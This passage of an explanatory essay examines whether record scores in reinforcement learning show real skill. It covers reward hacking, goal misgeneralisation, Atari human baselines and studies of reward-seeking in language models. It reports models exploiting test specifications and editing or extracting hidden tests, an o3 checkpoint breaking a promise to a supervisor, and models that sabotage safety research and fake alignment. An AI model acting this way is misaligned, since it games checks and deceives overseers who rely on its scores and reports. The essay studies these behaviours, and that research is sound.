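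They also argue that better algorithms make accurate rewards more important. A weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and learn something close to the intended behaviour, whereas a strong one finds the loophole. This would explain why, in some experiments, the true objective improves along with the proxy at first and then collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

### When two rewards can disagree

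Examples cannot show how common such loopholes are. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked instead when a proxy is certain to be safe. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order. In symbols, rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable if some policies π and π′ satisfy

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under each reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change that improves the proxy can never make the true return worse.

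Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. This reversal makes the rewards hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, no such reversal exists, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

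That changes if the robot can act by chance. Compare these two policies:

| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True value (all rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 each, never the kitchen | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The proxy ranks the second policy higher, but the owner would prefer the first. Skalse and colleagues study finite environments where the robot may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions with any probabilities. They prove that any two rewards will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and so be hackable, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless for training.

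The proof relies on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s,a)Fᵖ(s,a)

Here Fᵖ(s,a) is the discounted number of times that policy π is expected to take action a in state s, and R(s,a) is the reward for doing so. A policy's visit counts define a point in space, and each reward defines the direction in which total discounted reward increases fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in policy always raises the total under one and lowers it under the other. Stochastic policies make such small changes possible. Considering only near-optimal policies does not prevent this, because small changes are possible among them too.

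The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never choose actions at random. As long as the policies do not all produce the same visit counts, every true reward has at least one proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent or useless. Designers still have to find such a proxy, and one that looks sensible may be hackable. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that counts clean rooms ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the owner values the kitchen at 3 and the other two at only 2.5 together.

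The theorem does not show how much harm a proxy will do or how likely that harm is. A pair of policies counts even if the owner would barely notice the difference, or if training would never produce either policy. The definition also treats both directions of disagreement alike. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue a policy that did. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

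*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the condition for an unhackable proxy too restrictive. It argues that a good definition of hacking should exclude proxies unrelated to the true objective and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Such a definition would be closer to what people usually mean by hacking. CoastRunners would plausibly qualify, since hitting targets is a reasonable proxy for racing along a course lined with them, and the boat raced terribly.

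### Whether the examples are only anecdotes

Sceptics can reply that a catalogue of failures is a set of selected anecdotes. People submit striking failures, such as the boat that catches fire, and leave out the many training runs that went as planned, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the list. The errors also look easy to fix once someone has seen them. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that engineers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care.

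The first half of this reply is right about the catalogue, but other researchers have since counted failures systematically. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one setting, a model had to record enough confirmed sales to reach a quota, but could reach it only by logging an invalid sale. In another, one of the tests for a coding problem expected a wrong answer, and the model could either write code to match it or decline to submit. Every leading model they tested exploited the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

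They also compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model exploited the specification more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. Some of this increase may reflect ability, because the earlier models had more trouble getting far enough in the complicated settings to cheat. Because the test designers put a loophole in every setting, the rates measure how often a model takes an available exploit, not how often real tasks contain one.

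The second half of the reply is stronger. Changing the reward does fix the grid race, and a fixed reward may produce the skill its designers wanted. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and in these examples the score did not reveal it. OpenAI's boat looked like a success until people watched it. A burning boat going the wrong way is easy to spot, but a fault may be much harder to see in a task such as chip layout, where experts have to judge a finished design by many measures.

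Fixing one loophole also does not guarantee that training will avoid the next. Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes that did not alter the reward, including prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer record of past moves. In another of their grid tasks, where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, the exploration prompts delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. Rogero (2026), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the risks of advanced AI, concludes from recent evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models increasingly cheat on tests, and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. This evidence makes it hard to dismiss reward hacking as a problem of early, careless experiments, though it doesn't show that any particular record missed the intended task.

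### When an exploit counts as skill

Another reply is that exploiting a bug can itself be a skill. Speedrunners, who try to complete video games as fast as possible, use glitches to walk through walls or skip most of a game, and audiences admire them for it. Hemmingsen (2020) argues in *Code is Law* that speedrunners treat a game's code as its physics, not its rules. If a character can pass through a wall, the code allows it, whatever the programmers intended. He compares this with the Fosbury Flop, a backwards high-jump technique that was unexpected but broke no rule.

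By this standard, the Q*bert network's play was legitimate. It used only the joystick movements available to any player and found a bug that many people had missed in years of playing the game. Krakovna and colleagues partly agree. When researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, Krakovna and colleagues regard an exploit as a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given.

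However, speedrunners prohibit hacking the software and modifying the hardware, and they agree on each category's goal before comparing times. Some categories require only finishing the game, others require collecting every item, and "glitchless" categories exclude glitches. It can still be unclear which techniques belong in a glitchless run. Ricksand examined several theories for deciding this and found that none settled every case.

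Krakovna and colleagues face the same difficulty with AI. They place the upside-down Lego block on a spectrum with AlphaGo's Move 37, a move against Lee Sedol that astonished Go experts and proved pivotal, and say that no objective method separates the two kinds of surprise. That is true if we consider only how unexpected a solution is, but we can separate these two cases by the purpose of the task. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, and Move 37 helped it do so under the ordinary rules. The upside-down block did not produce the stack that the designers of the Lego task wanted.

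Whether an exploit counts therefore depends on what people are using the score to show. The Q*bert bug is evidence that an algorithm can raise a given program's score, although the network failed to exploit it in 22 of 30 games, but it is not evidence that the network can play Q*bert as people normally understand the game. OpenAI's boat fails by OpenAI's own standard, because the company had put the game in a benchmark for racing. A speedrunner's record avoids this confusion because everyone knows its category and rivals are allowed to use the same glitches.

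The same choice now affects tests of the most capable language models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code containing information about the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted such exploits as failures, but rose beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable when it counted them as successes.

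## The view that a high score leaves open what was learned

Engineers could have stopped OpenAI's boat from circling by correcting its reward. The third view is that even a correct reward does not determine what a system learns. Training compares policies only by the reward they earn in the situations that come up, so it cannot distinguish between two policies that act alike in those situations but would act differently elsewhere.

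A high score leaves open what was learned because expected return counts each reward only as often as the policy reaches it. If a state never occurs in training, what the policy would do there can't raise or lower the total. Training never uses the reward for that state, even if the designer specified it correctly.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies a failure that can result, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward expresses. A robot that has learned the wrong goal might walk steadily to the wrong house, which is different from slipping on ice because it lacks an ability. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward hacking, because the system scores badly even on its own training reward once conditions change. OpenAI's boat, an example of reward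 hacking, earned a high reward while racing badly.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and touching an obstacle on the way kills the character. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few.

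Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training, getting the coin and running right had always led to the same place.

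A later rerun shows how a score can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps reached the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, and kept moving right when it missed the coin. The coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end, and a baseline agent that ignored the coin still picked it up in 55.50% of levels. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

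"Run right" is only a guess about what the agent learned. In training the coin always lay beside a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going.

The network also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same reward.

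In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape. Nothing in training had required them to decide, so it is hard to call the original reward correct or incorrect for the new maze.

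A third game rewarded only opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They suggest that agents tend to learn substitutes that are easier to recognise than the real goal or that, like keys, come up more often.

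### How much variety is enough

More varied training can correct these goals without any change to the reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. People who think a correct reward is enough can fairly cite these results, since *Reward is enough* always assumed a rich environment. But the experimenters knew which two goals they had to separate, and in a more complicated task people may not notice that two goals coincide.

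Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that rare exceptions may not be enough to rule out a substitute goal. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the substitute goal there can lose a substantial amount of the real reward. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, a share α of training levels is distinguishing, and training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, some policy that pursues the substitute goal on every level meets this standard, because it loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α.

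For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within an allowed shortfall of 0.02. If 90% of the levels in deployment are distinguishing and the policy loses 0.8 on each, its average loss rises to 0.72. The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass training, since it does not model which policies training tends to find.

In experiments with simple mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained on a fixed mix of levels learned the wrong goal when few of the levels distinguished it from the intended one. In two of the three games, the problem persisted until such levels made up about 10% of the mix, while in the third, 1% was enough to prevent it. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every game.

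To prevent goal misgeneralisation, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. If a mouse always runs to the top-left corner of a maze, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is somewhere else. A program that searches for high regret will therefore select more mazes with the cheese elsewhere, without anyone having to identify the mouse's mistake. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation for any mix of the available levels.

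The tested versions of the method usually did better than ordinary training, but in the game with keys and chests, one did worse because its estimate of the best achievable return was wrong. The method also needs a way to create or find distinguishing levels, and a reward that is correct in them. Maze games meet both conditions, but a system that rewards helpful conversation may meet neither, because its reward is a proxy and nobody can list every situation the system will face.

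A high score on more of the same levels therefore cannot show which goal a record-setting system learned. A test has to use situations where goals that coincided in training would lead to different behavior. Later attacks on Go programs similarly looked for positions that ordinary play seldom reaches.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

An agent that always gets the coin in training also always gets the reward, so its behaviour fits the goal of getting reward as well as the goal of getting the coin. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue reward for its own sake. He described reward as an event in training that strengthens whatever processing led to it.

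Suppose engineers reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens those patterns. The network doesn't have to represent the reward at all. Training selects for high reward, but just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as rubbish ending up in bins. Turner compares this with evolution, as do Langosco and colleagues. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love.

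The opposing view is that capable systems will come to pursue reward, or something close to it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* names the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith among its proponents. One argument is that each task has its own substitutes for reward, whereas working out what the automated grader will score highly helps with every task. Training on thousands of different tasks should therefore strengthen this habit more than any habit that helps with only one.

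The argument that training produces reward-seeking is more persuasive for language models than for game-playing agents. CoinRun's agent knew nothing about reinforcement learning, but a language model has read about rewards, tests and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system whose main aim is the reward signal. He also points out that reward hacking does not refute him, because a model can find an unintended solution, such as code written to fit the tests, without valuing the reward. OpenAI's boat-racing agent likewise earned record scores with no concept of a score.

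Training scores cannot resolve this disagreement. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motivation that could survive training. A model might value reward or continued use for its own sake, seek them as a means to some other long-term aim, or follow a collection of habits that happened to earn reward. In their most successful forms, all three would produce the same behaviour in training.

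Models' written reasoning offers some evidence of what they learned. In March 2026 OpenAI reported on how its language model o3 reasoned about graders and oversight during a part of training that aimed at capability and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of responses in which o3 remarked that it might be taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader reasoning about scoring and oversight also increased, including on ordinary engineering tasks. In at least one test it increased even though the responses did not get longer.

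But the considerations a model writes down may differ from the ones it acts on. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of responses at the end of this training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had only stopped writing down the old ones.

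### Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tried to settle the question by experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that a model repeats and acts on as if it were true. If a model is reward-seeking, changing its belief about what the grader rewards should change its behaviour.

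Simply telling the model what the grader wants does not work well, because it may not believe the claim or may recognise a test. In one trial a model said that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the belief into the model through further training, or finetuning, on invented documents:

1. They choose a feature of computer code that has no right answer. For example, Python programmers can build a list with a loop over several lines or with a single expression called a list comprehension.
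2. They describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as the users of AI coding tools, prefers loops.
3. A language model extracts facts from these descriptions and expands them into about 4,600 documents for each side, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents cover only what the grader and the users prefer. They never show an AI model complying, because the trained model might simply imitate it.
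4. They train one copy of the model on both sets of documents.
5. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
6. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The experiment needs the users as a second authority. If the documents covered only the grader, a helpful model might conclude that users probably liked comprehensions too, and write them for the users' sake. Early versions of the experiment had this problem. When the documents give users the opposite preference, the model can't be switching to comprehensions to please them.

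The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as follows:

Grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is the feature (comprehensions), ¬f is the alternative (loops), G is the grader and D is the other authority. The first term is how often the first copy uses f, having learned that the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers ¬f. The second term is how often the second copy uses f, having learned the reverse. Some invented rates show how to read the gap:

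| Invented model | First copy: grader prefers comprehensions | Second copy: users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Keeps its own habit | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Follows users | 25% | 70% | −45 points |

A general liking for comprehensions cannot produce a gap, because both copies share it.

Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to change further. Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting and averaging across features. Rates of 98% and 90% differ by 8 points, as do rates of 54% and 46%, but the log-odds gap is about 1.69 for the first pair and 0.32 for the second.

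### Checks on models with known training

The method is useful only if it gives the right answer for models whose preferences researchers already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, every gap favoured the authority that the version had learned to please.

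On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, since the extra training did move the gap towards users. It also means the size of a single gap is hard to interpret, so comparing a model before and after training is safer.

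Redwood Research provided a more independent check. It had trained two models on programming tasks with a reward for passing tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on comprehensions was 33 points in the original model and 86 points in the version that had learned to edit the tests. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

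The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so these models seem to have learned something broader than one trick. Redwood separately had the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly, which fits the larger increase.

### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different stages, from the same part of o3's training that OpenAI had studied. They used three features of coding style and compared every pair among four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law. They therefore trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

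Whenever the grader was one of the two authorities, the average gap in its favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints probably hadn't just become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. The increase was clear on short programming tasks and on a task that involved a promise, but weaker and less consistent on two other tasks.

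A preference for a code style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. The new documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then received a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, based on about 300 trials for each figure.

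| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and it then kept the promise more often than the early checkpoint did. An honesty test with a known grader could therefore have ranked the late checkpoint as more trustworthy. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify records, also produced a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

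These results weaken the view that reinforcement learning teaches language models only to do tasks, with no regard for who is grading, but they do not refute Turner's narrower claim. A model that seeks its grader's approval may value the approval itself, or may want it because it protects some other aim, such as avoiding modification. The definition of reward-seeking is meant to cover both. The experiment also did not offer the model the choice that would matter most to Turner, between finishing a task without reward and receiving the reward without doing the task.

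The trend comes from a single training run, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most tasks were short, and most results concern coding style. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training settings extensively before the method worked reliably, and on some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had learned. Finding no gap in a new model could therefore mean either that the model was not reward-seeking or that the documents had failed.

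### When learned behaviour spreads

Reward can also affect behaviour far from the task it was meant to teach. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow habit to general misbehaviour.

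Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. Models that learned to cheat this way also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one where an AI trading assistant could benefit by framing a colleague for breaking the rules.

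MacDiarmid and colleagues had found a simple way to limit the spread, called inoculation prompting, and it also worked for Jose and Stastny. It involves telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its scores for other misbehaviour stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. This strongly supports the third view, because models trained with and without the instruction had the same tests and reward and all learned to cheat, but behaved differently elsewhere. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation, so the remedy may depend on the model or the setting.

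Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same message before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find faults in tests. The model seemed to accept the message, defending it in debates and approving of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it misbehaved more than models that had not seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

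This raises a doubt about Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning, which relies on similar documents to change beliefs. The doubt is less serious than it looks because, in a further experiment, Jose and Stastny found that documents could create a new association but failed to override an existing one. The honesty results therefore deserve more caution than the coding results, since honesty is already familiar to a model, while a grader's taste in list comprehensions is probably new to it.

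Misbehaviour does not always spread so widely. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four games with built-in loopholes and found that the exploits they learned carried over to other tasks only "in structured but limited ways". OpenAI tested its late o3 checkpoint for the kind of broad misalignment Anthropic had described. It found no such misalignment in those tests, possibly because successful cheating had been rare during the checkpoint's training.

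Good behaviour can spread as well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI added a small amount of realistic conversation data to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning mix. In these conversations, they rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation.

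When the added conversations covered only health, the model also improved on tests of deception and reward hacking unrelated to health. When the conversations left out health and science, the model still improved on health tests that used criteria written by doctors. Harmful prompts also had less effect on it. In a separate comparison, a model with this training held up better against finetuning on bad medical advice than a model with no reinforcement learning did, but the effect of the new conversations can't be separated there from that of the rest of the training.

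A reward-seeking model could produce some of the same improvements. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may do well on alignment tests by working out what their graders reward, and a model rewarded for honesty in training conversations has had practice at this. The resistance to harmful prompts suggests a deeper change, but a contrastive test like the one used on o3 would be more direct evidence. If the model stayed honest after learning that its grader rewarded something else, its honesty would not depend on the grader.

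## Which humans were beaten, and under what rules

All three views try to explain record results, so they depend on how impressive those results are. Most claims of human-level or superhuman play in Atari games rely on comparison with one professional games tester. In 2015 DeepMind presented DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score, and reported that it played about as well as the tester. Researchers still use that tester's scores as the human baseline.

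### The tester and the record holders

The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played it roughly 20 times for up to five minutes each, and DeepMind averaged the scores. The tester used the same emulator as DQN (software that imitates the console), had no sound and could not pause or save. These conditions are sensible for comparing a program with a newcomer, but "professional" describes the tester's job, not long experience of these particular games. Toromanoff and colleagues call the same scores a "beginner" baseline in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*

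*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari benchmark, had used an even weaker human standard, the average score from five games by someone who had never played an Atari 2600. It added that these scores were not meant as accurate human-level benchmarks.

Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for comparing DQN with the tester:

Human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (tester − random)

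Here "random" is the score from choosing actions at random, which counts as 0%, while the tester's score counts as 100%. The formula puts games with very different scoring systems on one scale, but the result depends on which human score is used. For Pong, *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) lists the tester's score as 9.3, which puts DQN at 132%. Later tables list the human score as 14.6, citing the same 2015 source, and with that figure DQN would get only 112%.

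Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the tester with the world record, using records from the Twin Galaxies website:

Record-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (record − random)

Suppose that in some game random play scores 100, the tester 5,000 and the record holder 500,000, and an agent scores 20,000. The two formulas give:

Against the tester: (20,000 − 100) / (5,000 − 100) = 406%

Against the record: (20,000 − 100) / (500,000 − 100) = 4%

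The agent has far outscored a newcomer but has covered 4% of the gap between random play and the best human score. In real games, the gap between the tester's score and the record varies enormously. The last column of this table applies the record formula to the tester's scores, using data that Toromanoff and colleagues collected.

| Game | Random | Tester | Record | Tester against the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
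| Freeway | 0.01 | 29.6 | 38 | 78% |
| Private Eye | 34 | 69,571 | 101,800 | 68% |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 30.5 | 864 | 3.4% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 243 | 6,952 | 290,090 | 2.3% |
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,669 | 621,535 | 0.25% |
| Video Pinball | 15,721 | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | 0.002% |

A program that beats the tester at Freeway is playing fairly close to the best human level, but it can beat the tester at Video Pinball and still be far below that level. On the tester's scale, the record holders have a median score of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%, with Video Pinball alone accounting for more than three-quarters of the mean. Rainbow, which added six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200%, above the tester's level but far below the record holders' median.

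World records are also flawed baselines. A record is the best score anyone has submitted, whereas researchers usually report an agent's average score. In Pong and Bowling, the record is a perfect score, so an agent can at best equal it. In seven other games, the record is 999,999 or 1,000,000, which is probably as high as the score counter goes. In Asterix, the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million. Toromanoff and colleagues found that an agent could play almost perfectly, pass that limit many times and still finish with a low score.

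### Settings that change the score

Researchers who use the same games and human scores can still get different results because they choose different settings. Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a standard protocol called SABER, which extends earlier recommendations by Machado and colleagues.

| Setting | Common earlier practice | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | The same actions always produce the same game | The emulator repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time |
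| Lives | A training episode ends when the agent loses its first life | An episode ends only when the game is over |
| Actions | The agent has only the actions that do something in that game | The agent has all 18 actions |
| Time limit | 5 or 30 minutes | 100 hours, or 5 minutes without any reward |
| Reported score | The best version of the agent | The average of 100 consecutive training episodes |

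Randomness matters because an agent in a fully predictable game can memorise a successful sequence of moves and repeat it without reacting to the screen. Ending an episode at the first lost life signals to the agent that losing a life is bad, which the score alone may not do.

Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% of the world records. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it with SABER's rules on randomness, lives and actions, but kept the 30-minute limit, the median fell to 2.61%. This drop of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and DQN when both trained under the same rules. A reader comparing scores from different papers could easily mistake a change of settings for a better algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues had the resources for only one training run on most games, but when they repeated 14 of the games five times, the median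 varied by only about 0.2 points.

Time limits have an especially large effect in games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where a good agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gave its agents 30 minutes per game, compared with 5 in the 2015 evaluation. In a game like Atlantis, that change alone can multiply the score by six. If the human score still comes from five-minute games, the agent could reach 600% of it while playing no better than the human.

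The best agent that Toromanoff and colleagues tested was their own Rainbow-IQN, which combines Rainbow with another learning method. They compared it with records in 58 games:

| Time limit | Median score against the record | Records beaten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.81% | 1 |
| None (SABER) | 3.13% | 4 |

In three of the four games where Rainbow-IQN beat the record, it was still scoring after 100 hours. Toromanoff and colleagues oppose time limits because people needed several hours to set many of the records. That is a good reason not to stop an agent after five minutes, but removing the limit gives the agent a different advantage, because a person cannot play for 100 hours without sleep. Fan prefers a 30-minute limit because in games like Kangaroo an agent can repeat the same loop forever, but a 30-minute score is hard to compare with a record that took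 several hours. A fair comparison would need human experts to play under the same limit as the agent, and neither set of records meets that condition.

### Why the agents fell short of the records

A capable agent can still score low against the records if its training reward differs from the game's score. Rainbow and many similar programs limit every reward to between −1 and 1, so that one set of training settings can work for games with very different scores. In Bowling, this makes the large bonus for a run of strikes worth no more than a single pin. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and knock the pins down one at a time, which earned it a high total under the limited reward.

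Other agents missed opportunities that a person would notice. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while collecting it keeps the player alive longer. The agents did not learn to collect fuel, so they died early. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappeared when the agent changed level, and it learned to collect the same one over and over until time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in four other games.

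These examples support the view that an agent can set a record score without doing the intended task, and they show that a weak human baseline can hide the failure. An agent stuck in a loop may still beat someone with two hours of practice, and a report that it reached "200% of human level" would give readers no reason to check how it played. Comparing its score with the world record would at least show that it had missed most of the available points.

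### An average above the world record

*Agent57* (2020) introduced a DeepMind program that beat the human tester in all 57 games of the usual Atari set. Fan found that the leading programs of the time had left at least 35 of the 57 human world records unbroken, so Agent57 broke at most 22. Fan also gives it a mean score of 125.92% against those records, but this average doesn't show that it beat the best people in most games.

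Both findings can be true. A hypothetical agent that scores 500%, 60%, 30%, 20% and 15% of the records in five games has a mean of 125% and a median of 30%, and has broken one record. The one game in which it can score almost without limit raises its mean above 100%, although it loses to the record holder in the other four.

The median avoids this problem, but it doesn't reflect how well an agent does in its best and worst games. Fan points out that researchers could raise it by adjusting their algorithm for the few games near the middle. Toromanoff and colleagues keep the mean but cap each game's score at 200%, so one game out of 57 can add at most about 3.5 percentage points. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that an agent called LBC has a mean above 10,000% on the tester's scale, but 76.67% when its scores are compared with world records and capped. It concludes that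 claims to have surpassed human performance hold only against the human tester with two hours of practice.

Fan proposes judging agents by how many records they break and how quickly they learn, with a limit of 200 million frames of training. The leading agent on this benchmark is GDI, which Fan helped to create and which *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) describes. Fan's role doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to check the results on measures that GDI's developers did not choose. GDI also illustrates the problem with means. Its mean against the records is 154.27%, yet 35 of the records were still unbroken when Fan reported that score.

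Researchers still use the tester's scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses them as fixed reference points for 26 games, but only to put differences between programs on a common scale, and the tester's skill hardly matters for that purpose.

### Fifty-three years of practice

Agents also get far more practice than the people they play against. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so half an hour of play is 108,000 frames. Fan uses this to convert training into days of continuous play:

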